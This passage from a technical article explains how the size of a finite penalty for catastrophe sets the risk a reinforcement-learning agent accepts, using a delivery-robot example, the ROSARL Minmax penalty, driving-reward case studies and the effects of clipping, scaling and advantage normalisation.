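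The theorem also describes optimal policies, which a real learner may not find. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether the theorem still holds when a neural network represents the values or the policy. Their proof relies on the penalty lowering values outside the viability kernel without changing those inside. In a network, the same parameters produce both, so updating one may change the other. Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, because very large ones can cause numerical problems.

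*Viability of Future Actions* provides some evidence on how large the penalty must be for learners that use entropy regularisation, a common technique that adds a reward for keeping the choice of actions random. Every action then keeps some probability, so no finite penalty rules out unsafe actions completely. If the penalty is above a finite threshold, however, the most probable action in every state is safe, and a designer can deploy a policy that always takes it. The threshold depends on the size of the reward for randomness, and a large enough reward outweighs any fixed penalty. If failure ends the episode, the agent also loses its future rewards for randomness, so the designer can add a smaller penalty.

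The researchers trained neural networks in this way on two simulated tasks and then tested their most probable actions. In the first task, the reward increased as a pendulum leaned closer to 40 degrees, an angle from which its motor could not recover, and falling to 90 degrees brought a penalty of 90. The network learned to lean the pendulum towards the target but stop short, and it avoided failure in every test without outside disturbances. In the second task, a hopper avoided failure in 89% to 100% of undisturbed episodes on average, depending on the reward for randomness. These results varied considerably between training runs, which the researchers attribute to learners that settled on suboptimal policies. A large penalty can evidently work with neural networks, but the theorem covers only learners that have found an optimal policy, so it does not rule out falls like the hopper's.

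## What level of risk a finite penalty accepts

When each action has only one possible result, a large enough penalty keeps an optimal agent away from any catastrophe it can avoid. But the delivery robot usually gets past the stairs and only sometimes falls, so the size of the penalty determines how much extra reward would justify a given increase in the probability of falling.

### The penalty that changes the route

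Suppose the designer adds a one-off penalty P for falling. With a 1% risk of falling, the short route's expected return drops from 14.8 to 14.8 − 0.01P, while the long route still returns 5. The two returns are equal when P is 980, so the robot takes the short route if P is smaller and the long route if P is larger. With a penalty of 900, which is 45 times the reward for a delivery, the robot therefore still takes the short route and falls exactly as often as it would with no penalty.

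Now suppose better wheels cut the chance of a fall from 1% to 0.1%. The short route is then worth 14.98 − 0.001P, so the choice changes only at P = 9,980. A penalty of 1,000, which was enough to keep the robot on the long route and prevent falls with the old wheels, is no longer large enough. The robot goes back to the stairs and falls about once in a thousand deliveries.

The general rule is that an agent prefers the safer of two policies only if

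P > (reward gained by taking the risk) / (probability of catastrophe added)

The reward gained includes everything except the penalty. For the robot, it is 9.8 points at a risk of 1% and 9.98 points at a risk of 0.1%, which gives the two figures above. If a catastrophe becomes ten times less likely and the reward gained stays the same, the penalty must be about ten times as large, so no finite penalty is enough for every probability. The case where outcomes are certain is easier because the added probability is then either 0 or 1.

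### One penalty, many accepted risks

The rule also works in reverse, to find the risk that a given penalty accepts. If the safe route is L steps longer than the short one, the robot takes the stairs whenever the chance of a fall is below L/(P + 20). (The 20 is the reward for the delivery, which a fall also forfeits.)

| Extra steps on the safe route | Risk accepted at P = 980 | Risk accepted at P = 9,980 |
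|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 40 | 4% | 0.4% |

So a penalty of 980 doesn't correspond to any particular level of safety. The robot accepts a 4% chance of falling to save 40 steps but only a 0.1% chance to save one. In a building with many staircases, the accepted risk differs at each of them, and it changes when moving the furniture changes how many steps the riskier route saves.

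An explicit constraint limits the probability of failure instead. With a budget of 0.5%, the robot may not use stairs with a 1% risk, however long the alternative route is. But in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out that this kind of constraint, which limits expected cost, still permits rare disasters in individual episodes. They require the probability of failure to be exactly zero, and describe this as the limiting case in which the budget is zero or the cost is infinite.

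An infinite penalty gives every policy with any risk of failure an expected return of minus infinity, so a policy that fails once in a million episodes ranks no higher than one that fails every other episode. That would be acceptable if the agent always had a risk-free option, but most physical systems don't offer one, so an infinite penalty isn't a practical way to eliminate risk.

### The Minmax penalty

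To apply the rule, a designer has to know how much the agent's possible policies differ in reward and in risk. *ROSARL* uses worst-case figures for both, so that one penalty covers every task in an environment. It considers undiscounted episodes that end in either a safe or an unsafe state, and it replaces the reward for reaching an unsafe state with a single large negative number. The Minmax penalty is the smallest penalty that makes the optimal policy safe for any task rewards between R_min and R_max. A "safe" policy here is one that minimizes the probability of an unsafe ending, though that minimum may still be well above zero.

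The calculation uses two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the expected length of the longest episode, among policies that do eventually finish. The controllability, written κ here, measures how much the agent's choices affect the chance of an unsafe ending. In the proof, it is a lower limit on the difference in that chance between two policies that are not equally safe. The original version of *ROSARL* puts the reward for an unsafe ending below

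min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) D/κ}

The second term applies the exchange-rate rule to the worst case. At worst, the riskier policy earns R_max on each of D steps while the safer one earns only R_min, so the riskier policy gains at most (R_max − R_min)D in extra reward. The smallest probability the risk could add is κ.

In the stairwell, rewards range from −1 to 19, an episode can last 50 steps, and taking the stairs adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a fall. The formula gives −20 × 50/0.01, or −100,000. This is about a hundred times the penalty of 980 that the robot needs, because neither route comes close to earning 19 points on every step. With the better wheels, the formula gives −1,000,000. Both figures cover only policies that don't randomize. A policy that took the stairs on one randomly chosen trip in a thousand would add only 0.001 percentage points to the risk, and policies that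 took them even less often would bring κ arbitrarily close to zero.

*ROSARL* reports training an agent with many different penalties in a chain walk, a small environment whose states form a row. When the penalty was too small, the resulting policy could be unsafe, and when it was too large, learning took longer. The paper therefore looks for the smallest sufficient penalty, even though any enormous penalty would also rank the policies correctly.

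### Does the formula hold?

According to the theorem in the original version, a penalty harsher than the formula's value makes the optimal policy safe for every reward function, and any milder penalty makes it unsafe for every reward function. Simple examples show that the first claim holds only under an added condition and that the second is wrong.

A robot that loses 1 point on every move, including the one that reaches the goal, stands one move from lava and ten moves from the goal. If the reward for touching the lava is −2, the optimal policy is to step into it, because the robot loses 2 points that way and 10 by walking to the goal. The formula wrongly implies that this penalty is enough to make the optimal policy safe. R_min and R_max are both −1, so the second term of the formula is zero and the formula gives −1, which is less harsh than −2.

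The proof assumes that no policy can earn more than it would by receiving R_max on every step of the longest episode. When R_max is negative, a policy can do better than that by finishing early. If every reward is positive, a short safe episode may earn less than the proof assumes. The proof works if zero lies between R_min and R_max, as it does in the stairwell. Otherwise, the designer can fix the formula by replacing a negative R_max or a positive R_min with zero. For the robot beside the lava, the corrected formula gives −10 or lower, which is enough.

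The claim about milder penalties fails whenever the safe path is also the most rewarding. Suppose the two routes in the stairwell swap lengths, so the safe one takes 5 steps and the one past the stairs takes 15. Without any penalty, the safe route returns 15 and the other returns 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × (−15) = 4.8. The robot already avoids the stairs, but the formula still gives −100,000. Whether a mild penalty leaves the optimal policy unsafe therefore depends on the task.

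The later account of *ROSARL*, a 2024 conference poster, replaces the exact formula for the Minmax penalty with lower and upper bounds, both of which depend on the diameter and the controllability. It also reports that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works for every environment.

### Estimating the penalty during training

D and κ are hard to measure, so the researchers let the agent estimate a sufficient penalty from its own value function. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version. The agent tracks the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference between them as the penalty for an unsafe step. The method works with any learning algorithm and has no settings to tune.

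The penalty can feed back into the estimates and increase the next penalty. If the agent fails half the time from some state, a penalty of 100 lowers the value of that state by 50, which may widen the range of values used to set the penalty. This effect almost disappears when failures are rare. In the stairwell, no state is truly worth more than 19 or less than about −50, so the rule gives a penalty of about 69. At a risk of 1%, this lowers the value of the short route by only 0.69 points, and the robot keeps using the stairs. The penalty might grow larger in practice, because a learner's estimates are noisy and one fall can push an estimate far below the true value. But the rule does not make the penalty grow in proportion to 1/κ, which the exchange rate requires.

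*ROSARL*'s experiments mostly cover more frequent dangers. In one, a gridworld agent starts next to lava and must reach a goal. The researchers varied the slip probability, which sets how unreliable the agent's moves are, from zero to 0.5. When moves were reliable, a fairly small learned penalty was enough to minimize failures. As the slip probability rose, the agent learned larger penalties and switched from a short path to a longer, safer one. Failures still became more common, which was unavoidable because the agent started beside the lava and sometimes slipped.

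A harder test used Safety Gym, OpenAI's collection of simulated robot tasks with hazards. The robot had to reach a goal within 1,000 steps, and the researchers changed the task so that touching a hazard ended the episode. They compared their method, which learns the penalty, with a standard learner and two learners that treat safety as an explicit constraint, set to allow no violations. All three earned high returns but failed fairly often because they took short, risky paths. The learner with the learned penalty failed far less often but earned lower returns, since the task also rewards moving directly towards the goal.

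The result is evidence that a constrained method is not automatically safer than a penalty. In theory, a budget of zero rules out every collision, but the constrained learners didn't find policies that met it. The researchers attribute this to how hard it is to maximize reward while minimizing cost. Early termination also helped the new method. In the original task, where the episode continues after a collision, the new method still had fewer violations than the others but struggled to earn reward.

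The Minmax penalty also treats every unsafe ending as equally bad. *ROSARL* suggests using a fraction of it for less serious accidents. This is sensible for a broken vase, but the guarantee covers only the full penalty, so the designer would again have to work out how much risk the smaller penalty allows.

### The risks that driving rewards accept

For self-driving cars, the accepted risk can be compared with how people drive. A collision penalty is one of the most common reward terms in research that uses the driving simulator CARLA, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025). In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) note that designers set this penalty by hand, and that its value is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of every other reward.

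Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found a way to interpret a finite penalty. They reviewed 19 publications and studied ten in detail. For each reward function in the nine that gave enough information, they calculated the undiscounted return of three trips: one in which the car reaches its destination, one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway, and one in which it stays parked.

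Staying parked should score higher than a guaranteed crash, but in seven of the nine reward functions the crash scored higher. Under those seven, driving scores higher than staying parked at any crash rate.

For the other two, Knox and colleagues looked for the point of indifference, the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

return if parked = p × return if successful + (1 − p) × return if crashed

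Utility theory assumes that such a point exists. Under its continuity axiom, for any three outcomes ranked from worst to best, some gamble between the worst and the best is exactly as good as the middle one. A designer who wants a catastrophe never to happen, whatever the reward, rejects this axiom, so no ordinary reward function can express that preference.

The number of successful trips for each crash at this point is p/(1 − p). A crashed trip covers half the distance, so the distance driven per collision is

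(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a successful trip

Suppose a successful one-kilometre trip earns 10 points, a crash loses 90 and staying parked earns nothing. Driving breaks even when 90% of trips succeed, or nine successful trips for each crash. That is 9.5 kilometres per collision, counting half a kilometre for the trip that ends in the crash. Any car that crashes less often than that has a higher expected reward from driving than from staying parked.

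All nine reward functions would allow a car to crash at least 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17 is estimated to. Knox and colleagues got that estimate by multiplying the rate of police-reported crashes for the age group by 37 to account for alcohol. They call it rough, but even if it were ten times too low, every reward function would still allow at least 200 times as many crashes. One of the nine papers was about a racing game, where ordinary road safety doesn't apply.

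Probably nobody chose these exchange rates deliberately. Eight research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Trial and error can produce good behaviour in the simulator without anybody checking what behaviour the reward would encourage elsewhere.

One argument for mild penalties is that a learner that still drives badly may learn not to move at all if the penalty is harsh. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but argue that it is a training problem and shouldn't determine how much risk the reward permits. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or raising the penalty gradually to its proper value as the driving improves.

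### More recent rewards

Some newer papers penalize collisions no more heavily relative to the reward for reaching the goal. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 points for reaching the goal and takes away 50 for a collision. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving, and takes away 10 for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point for reaching the goal and takes away 0.75 for each collision.

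The table applies the same calculation to these numbers alone, assuming that a parked car scores zero and a collision ends the trip. The first two papers also reward things such as speed, progress or smooth driving, so their exchange rates will differ once those rewards are included.

| Reward function | Successful trips per collision at which driving breaks even |
|---|---|
| *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* | 0.5 |
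| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, other vehicles | 0.4 |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, pedestrians and cyclists | 0.6 |
| Cornelisse and colleagues | 0.75 |

By these numbers, a car that hit a pedestrian on five trips and arrived safely on three would score the same as one that never moved. Cornelisse and colleagues' setup is even more lenient than the table suggests because episodes continue after a collision, so a car that hits something once and then reaches its goal still comes out 0.25 points ahead.

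Cornelisse and colleagues cite crash rates for human drivers ranging from one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco to one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres across the United States. If a successful trip is one kilometre long, holding an agent to the second rate would require a penalty about 800,000 times the reward for arriving.

Yet the simulated cars collided far less often than the reward would justify. In 10,000 test scenarios, an average of 0.44% of the cars in each scenario collided. The exchange-rate rule explains why such a small penalty can work. Each start and destination came from a recorded drive in which a human had reached the destination within nine seconds, so a car could usually arrive without hitting anything. Taking a risk gained it little or nothing, and even a mild penalty outweighs a very small gain. The same penalty could well lead to many more collisions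 in scenarios where cars had to give up more reward to be cautious.

The remaining collisions are still frequent by human standards. If the cars average 10 metres per second, a nine-second trip covers 90 metres, and they collide roughly once every 20 kilometres. This figure includes any contact between vehicles, while the American average includes only crashes reported to the police. Cornelisse and colleagues built the cars to populate simulations for testing other vehicles, and point out that designers can tune them to produce a chosen collision rate, so an exchange rate suits that purpose.

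A learner that hasn't found the best policy for its reward may also collide more often than that policy would. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) tested a reward that also accounts for the risk of a collision before one happens. In dense traffic, the collision rate was 38.8% with the complete reward, compared with about 62% with two partial versions. The 38.8% rate alone isn't enough to tell whether the best policy for that reward would collide as often or the learner fell short of it.

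A large penalty doesn't by itself ensure that the accepted risk is low, because its effect depends on the size of the other rewards. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025), which trains a car to keep a safe distance from the vehicles ahead and behind, suggests a penalty of about 3,000 for a crash. If each safe step earned 1 point, the penalty would equal the reward for 3,000 steps, but if each earned 100, it would equal the reward for only 30.

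Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, vary the collision penalty relative to the reward for progress. Their cars earn 0.25 points for each waypoint. The penalty for hitting another vehicle is a random weight between 0 and 1 multiplied by 1 + 0.1v, where v is the speed in metres per second. At 10 metres per second, the highest weight gives a penalty equal to the reward for eight waypoints. A weight of 0.1 gives a penalty smaller than the reward for one waypoint, and the car keeps driving after the collision, because a collision ends the trip only if the weight is at least 0.5.

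The speed factor addresses another weakness of a fixed penalty, which is the same for a scrape in a car park as for a high-speed crash. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a steeper version that multiplies the penalty by v² + 0.5. The penalty for a collision at 10 metres per second is then 67 times as large as at 1 metre per second, whereas under the formula of Sisask et al. it is less than twice as large.

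Knox and colleagues propose choosing the exchange rate more deliberately, by expressing every part of the reward in money. Governments already price small risks to life this way. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, so a one-in-a-million chance of a death counted as $11.60. A car with that figure in its reward would still take the risk for a large enough saving, but the designer could say how large, and others could dispute the number.

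## What a very large penalty does to value estimates and gradients

The learner has to find out from sampled episodes which policy is best under the chosen penalty. A very large, very rare penalty makes those samples noisy and produces occasional updates hundreds of times larger than the rest. Engineers can limit these updates in several ways, but some of these methods also change how much risk the agent accepts.

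### Comparing two routes by trial

Suppose the penalty for a fall is 1,000, just above the 980 at which the robot should change routes. The short route then returns 15 on 99 of every 100 trips and −1,005 on the other, so it averages 4.8, while the long route averages 5. The gap is 0.2 points, but the short route's return has a standard deviation of about 101.

The standard error of an average, its typical distance from the true mean, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of trips. To reduce it to 0.2, the robot has to take the short route about 257,000 times and fall about 2,600 times. Even then, the comparison is wrong about one time in six.

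| Penalty | Advantage of the long route | Standard deviation of the short route | Trips until the standard error equals the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 101 | 257,000 |
| 2,000 | 10.2 | 201 | 390 |
| 10,000 | 90.2 | 997 | 122 |
| 100,000 | 990.2 | 9,952 | 101 |

Doubling the penalty doubles the noise but makes the gap fifty times as wide. Further increases help less. With a fall probability of p, the number of trips needed approaches (1−p)/p as the penalty grows, which is 99 for a 1% risk and 999 for a 0.1% risk, or about one expected fall in both cases. No penalty can bring the number lower, because the robot can't learn about falls from trips in which it doesn't fall. At a 1% risk, it has a 37% chance of completing 99 trips without falling, and its average is then 15 whatever the penalty.

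At a penalty of 1,000, an agent that confuses the routes loses only 0.2 points of reward per trip, but the mistake matters to a designer who chose that penalty to stop the falls. Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best when outcomes are certain. If outcomes depend on chance, setting the penalty some margin above that minimum makes the intended preference learnable.

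Many learners are noisier than a plain average because they use a constant step size α, which gives recent trips more weight. If the learner updates its estimate towards the return of each trip, the estimate keeps fluctuating, with a standard deviation √(α/(2−α)) times that of the return. With a penalty of 1,000 and α = 0.1, the estimate's standard deviation is about 23 points. Reducing it to 0.2 points would require a step size of about 0.000008.

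### One fall in a shared network

When a neural network estimates the values, each update changes a weight in proportion to the error times the estimate's sensitivity to that weight. For a robot at the top of the stairs that has never fallen, the network estimates that the last step is worth 19 points. When the robot first falls, the target is −1,001, so the error is −1,020. If ordinary errors are about 1, this update changes the weights about a thousand times as much as an ordinary one.

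In a table of values, the change would affect a single entry. In a network, it also affects every state that uses the same weights. Suppose a simple network computes a state's value as a weighted sum of its features, and only those weights change. The top of the stairs and a harmless stretch of corridor have similar features, with feature vectors of length 1 and a dot product of 0.9. With a step size of 0.01, the fall lowers the value at the stairs by 10.2 points and the value of the corridor by 9.2.

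The corridor's value estimate is now far too low. Each ordinary visit corrects 1% of the remaining error, so the robot needs about 290 visits to bring the estimate within half a point. But these corrections also raise the estimate at the stairs, because the two states share weights. By the time the corridor's estimate has fully recovered, the estimate at the stairs has regained 8.3 of the 10.2 points it lost, and the network has lost most of what it learned from the fall.

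van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that the updates to a network's lower layers depend on both the error and the weights above those layers. Both grow in proportion to the targets, so doubling the targets quadruples the updates to the lower layers.

The researchers also tested rare, very large targets. They trained a small network to read binary numbers between 0 and 1,023, but every thousandth example was 65,535. The best step size for ordinary gradient descent was a tenth of the best step size with normalised targets. The smaller steps limited the damage from the large number, but they also meant that the network learned almost nothing between its appearances.

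Adaptive optimisers offer partial protection against very large gradients. Adam, the usual choice, divides each weight's update by a running measure of that weight's recent gradients. *Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) found that with Adam, all losses above about 1 changed the weights by roughly the same amount.

This protection also limits how much the agent can learn from a fall. Suppose each ordinary gradient has size 1 and a fall produces one of 1,020. With Adam's usual settings, the running measure of gradient size jumps from 1 to about 32, so the fall changes the weight by as much as about 32 ordinary updates. Ordinary updates then shrink to about a thirtieth of their normal size and take almost 6,000 more updates to recover to half of it. In van Hasselt and colleagues' test with rare targets, RMSprop, an optimizer similar to Adam, did about as badly as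 ordinary gradient descent.

### Clipping

A remedy that stabilizes training may still teach the robot to use the stairs. The table shows, for each method, the penalty at which the robot would switch to the long route if it had unlimited experience and a separate value estimate for every state.

| Method | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| No change | 980 |
| Clip every reward to between −1 and 1 | None is large enough |
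| Clip every error to between −1 and 1 | None is large enough |
| Pop-Art or return-based scaling | 980 |
| Square-root transform | About 13,500 |
| Signed-logarithm transform | About 6 × 10²⁸ |
| Categorical value head in the original units | 980, if its range is wide enough |

Reward clipping replaces any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. The DQN algorithm, which learned to play dozens of Atari games with the same settings, clipped rewards to between −1 and 1. For the delivery robot, the final step would earn 1 for a delivery and −1 for a fall of any severity. The long route then returns −14 + 1 = −13. A trip that is certain to end in a fall returns −5, so the clipped reward favours a fall down the stairs over a safe delivery.

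Clipping rewards worked well on Atari because collecting many small rewards usually leads to a high score. But van Hasselt and colleagues note that it makes the agent maximise how often it is rewarded instead of how much. Schaul and colleagues say clipping makes some games, including *Skiing*, impossible to solve.

A learner can instead keep the true reward and clip the error in its estimate, as DQN also did. Just before the last step of the short route, 99% of trips pull the estimate towards 19, and the 1% that end in a fall push it down with an error clipped to −1. The estimate settles at 18.99, while the true average at a penalty of 1,000 is 8.8. Raising the penalty does not change this estimate, because the clipped error stays the same.

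Gradient clipping limits the size of the whole weight update. If the learner stores its values in a table and handles one experience at a time, this is the same as clipping the error. With batches, the learner averages the gradients before clipping. One fall among 32 experiences gives an average gradient of about 32, and a limit of 0.5 shrinks the update to a sixty-fourth of its size, including the contribution of the other 31 experiences. The update keeps its direction, but over training, batches with falls count for less than they should.

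Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, found another side effect in a standard implementation of PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used algorithm that trains a policy and a value function together. The implementation limits the combined size of their gradients. When the value function has large errors, its gradient takes up most of that limit, and the policy hardly changes.

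Bates and colleagues trained agents to defend a simulated computer network and subtracted a constant from every reward, which should not change the best policy. The value gradient was 4.3 times as large as the policy gradient without the constant and 14.4 times as large with a constant of 1.5. If the two gradients apply to different weights, the policy's share of the limit on their combined size falls from about 23% to 7%. When they gave the policy and the value function separate networks and separate limits, and retuned some settings, the constant made little difference in the simpler version of the task. Their rewards did not include a penalty for a rare catastrophe, but a large penalty can cause large value errors in the same way.

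### Scaling the targets or the errors

Multiplying every reward in a task by the same positive number does not change how policies rank. Van Hasselt and colleagues' Pop-Art method uses this fact to keep the network's targets at a manageable size. It tracks a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets, and the network learns the normalised target (y − μ)/σ. Multiplying the network's output by σ and adding μ recovers the value in the original units.

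A fall changes μ and σ, and therefore the value that each output stands for. Suppose μ is 10 and σ is 5, so an output of 1 stands for a value of 15. After a fall, μ becomes 5 and σ becomes 100, and the same output would stand for 105. Pop-Art therefore adjusts the last layer at the same moment, so that the output becomes 0.1 and still stands for 15. The network learns from the fall only after this adjustment. In the test with binary numbers, normalising without the adjustment caused large errors on the ordinary numbers after each appearance of the large one.

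The normalised targets are also guaranteed to stay within a limit that depends on how quickly μ and σ adapt. If each new target has a weight of 0.0001 in the running statistics, every normalised target lies between −100 and 100, however large the penalty.

Return-based scaling, Schaul and colleagues' alternative, leaves the targets alone and divides the temporal-difference errors by a number σ, where

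σ² = Var(R) + Var(γ) E[G²]

R stands for the rewards, G for the returns from each step onward, and γ for the discount factor, which is set to zero on the last step of an episode. For a robot that always takes the short route with a penalty of 1,000, σ is about 61. Dividing by σ reduces an ordinary error of 1 to 0.016 and the first fall's error of 1,020 to 17, so the fall's error is still 1,020 times as large. The value estimates still converge to the true averages, so the exchange rate does not change.

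Both methods work well when all the rewards in a task are too large or too small. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that, without reward clipping, typical gradient sizes varied by a factor of more than a million between 57 Atari games. Pop-Art reduced this to a factor of less than a hundred, and in 32 of the games the agent did at least as well as one trained with clipped rewards.

In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018), a single agent learned all 57 games at once, with separate statistics for each. With unclipped rewards, its median score was 107% of a human player's, compared with 0.3% without Pop-Art. In *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) multiplied every reward in a simple catching game by 1,000. A standard learning algorithm scored 0.002, where 1 is perfect play, and the same algorithm with Pop-Art scored 0.996.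 When Luo made the rewards very small instead, both versions scored close to zero.

### Two reward scales in one task

A rare catastrophe is harder to rescale for, because the large penalty and the small everyday rewards belong to the same task and no single divisor suits both. If Pop-Art normalizes with the mean and standard deviation of the short route's returns at a penalty of 1,000, the ten-point difference between a short delivery and a long one shrinks to 0.1.

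*Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (Dann and Thangarajah, 2021) introduces a game called *Ponglantis* to test this weakness. It begins as the table-tennis game *Pong*, with 1 point for each win. After ten points it turns into the shooting game *Atlantis*, where rewards are about a thousand times larger. An agent with Pop-Art made almost no progress beyond *Pong*. Dann and Thangarajah think this was probably because the first large rewards increased the divisor so much that the learning signal from *Pong* almost vanished. The agent then played *Pong* too badly to reach *Atlantis* reliably.

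In repeat tests with smaller jumps, Pop-Art still did poorly when the rewards grew about a hundredfold, and it learned reliably only when they grew about tenfold. When *Atlantis* came first and *Pong* second, all the agents improved steadily, so the order matters as well as the size of the jump. The robot can fall down the stairs before it learns to deliver parcels well. But it must learn from small rewards to do its job at all, and falls inflate the divisor, which makes those rewards harder to learn from.

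The Atari game *Asterix* contains a rare, very large penalty. Its six-digit score counter returns to zero when a player reaches a million points, which gives the agent a reward of −1,000,000 in one step. The best policy is to stop scoring just before that happens. Schaul and colleagues found that Pop-Art's performance on this game collapsed repeatedly because its running statistics reacted sharply to each reset. Return-based scaling remained stable because it calculates σ from all of the agent's past experience, so one more reset changes σ little.

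*Skiing* poses a different problem because it gives a large negative reward at every step. A network's estimates normally start near zero, far above the true values. Schaul and colleagues report that the average estimate could take 500 million frames of play to become accurate. Setting the network's initial output to the average return removed most of this delay, and the agent passed human-level play after 2 billion frames, compared with 78 billion for an earlier agent, Agent57. The adjustment changes only where the estimates start, so it doesn't affect the exchange rate. It also doesn't help with a penalty that arrives once in a hundred trips, because the average return then matches neither the return from a safe trip nor the return from a fall.

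Dann and Thangarajah's remedy splits each reward into components that hold up to 1 point, 2 points, 4 points and so on. A penalty of 1,000 fills the first nine components and 95.5% of the tenth. The filled fraction of each component always lies between −1 and 1, and the agent learns a separate value for each fraction. To choose an action, it adds these values with weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on. Because expected values add up, the total equals the ordinary value, and the exchange rate between penalty and reward doesn't change.

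The researchers tested this in *Ponglantis* and in a version of *Pong* where the reward doubles with every point scored, up to about a million. Their agent scored much higher than the others in *Ponglantis* and learned to win the modified *Pong* comfortably, while Pop-Art essentially failed at both. Training had to give all the components similar importance, because when the large ones received proportionally more, the agent did worse than one using a square-root transform.

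### Transforms and categorical values

Instead of dividing by a constant, a designer can compress large targets more than small ones. The transform that several strong Atari agents use is close to a square root:

f(x) = sign(x) (√(|x| + 1) − 1) + εx

Here ε is a small constant, such as 0.001. The network learns the transformed value, and the learner applies the inverse to recover ordinary points. The final step's reward of 19 becomes 3.49 and a fall's −1,001 becomes −31.7, so the transformed value of a fall is only about nine times as large in magnitude as that of a delivery.

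The error comes from averaging the transformed outcomes before applying the inverse. Just before the last step of the short route, their average is 0.99 × 3.49 − 0.01 × 31.7, or about 3.14. The inverse turns this into 16 points, but the true average is 8.8. The robot therefore takes the stairs at a penalty of 1,000, and the designer would have to raise the penalty to about 13,500 to prevent this. If every outcome were certain, the transform would cause no error, because the inverse would exactly undo it.

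A signed logarithm, sign(x) ln(1 + |x|), compresses values much more strongly. It turns 19 into 3.0 and −1,001 into −6.9, and the recovered average is 17.1. The penalty needed to keep the robot off the stairs now has 29 digits. Dann and Thangarajah also explain that a convergence guarantee that can hold with the square root doesn't hold with a logarithm. Value learning converges when each update brings any two sets of estimates closer together, but the inverse of a logarithm is so steep that small differences between them can grow.

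A categorical value head replaces the single estimate with probabilities for a range of possible values. The design that Luo examined works as follows:

1. The learner transforms the target with the square-root formula and clips the result to between −300 and 300.
2. It divides the target between the two nearest of 601 evenly spaced points. For a fall, −31.66 becomes a weight of 0.66 on −32 and 0.34 on −31.
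3. Training shifts the network's probabilities towards these weights. The gradient for each point is the predicted probability minus the target weight, so it never exceeds 1 in size.
4. To read off a value, the learner averages the points by their probabilities and then applies the inverse transform.

The third step prevents a large penalty from producing a proportionally large gradient. But the first step brings back the square root's bias whenever outcomes are random. A designer can avoid this bias by placing the points in the original units, close together near zero and farther apart away from it, so that the average of the points is the true average.

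The points have to extend as far as the penalty. If the lowest is −300, a fall counts as −300 and the value before the last step is 15.8 instead of 8.8. The probabilities also have to be accurate, because at a penalty of 1,000, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of a fall changes the value by 1. The sampling noise remains, but it disrupts the rest of the network less.

### Advantage normalisation

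Policy-gradient methods such as PPO adjust the policy directly. They make an action more likely if it led to a higher return than expected and less likely if it led to a lower one. The difference between the actual and expected return is the action's advantage. Many implementations normalise the advantages in each batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

If a batch has 999 advantages of 1 and one of −1,000, the mean is almost zero and the standard deviation is about 32, so normalisation shrinks each 1 to 0.03 and the −1,000 to −32. Replacing the −1,000 with −100,000 would give the same two normalised values. When a batch contains only two distinct values, the result depends on how often each occurs and not on how far apart they are.

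Subtracting the mean can also reverse the effect of a small advantage. Suppose half the ordinary advantages in the batch are 1 and the rest are −1. The catastrophe pulls the mean down to about −1, so actions with an advantage of −1 end up at about zero and the learner no longer discourages them. An action with an advantage of −0.5 would become more likely. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) describes the opposite case, where a high mean turns small positive advantages negative. Removing normalisation improved its models' performance on validation problems.

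For the delivery robot, normalisation can push the policy towards the stairs despite the penalty. Suppose the robot learns from batches of 20 trips, half by each route, and the penalty is 2,000. The short route is then worse by 10.2 points on average. In the about 90% of batches with no fall, every short trip has a normalised advantage of 1, so the ten short trips together push the policy towards the stairs by 10. In a batch with one fall, dividing by the much larger standard deviation shrinks every advantage, and the total push away from the stairs is only 2.2. Averaged over all batches, the net push is 8.8 per batch towards the stairs.

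An infinite penalty wouldn't help, since it would increase the push away from the stairs only to 2.3. If the learner subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the average push is 51 away from the stairs, as the designer intended. Batches of several thousand trips would also solve the problem, because nearly every batch would contain falls and the divisor would vary little. Bista gives the noise in these statistics as one reason PPO often trains more stably with large batches.

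Researchers training language models have run into the same effect. He, He and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, 2026) wanted a model to answer a question only if its chance of being right exceeded a level p set by the user. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses p/(1−p) points, so answering is worthwhile exactly when the chance of being right is above p. The penalty is 1 at p = 0.5 and 9 at p = 0.9.

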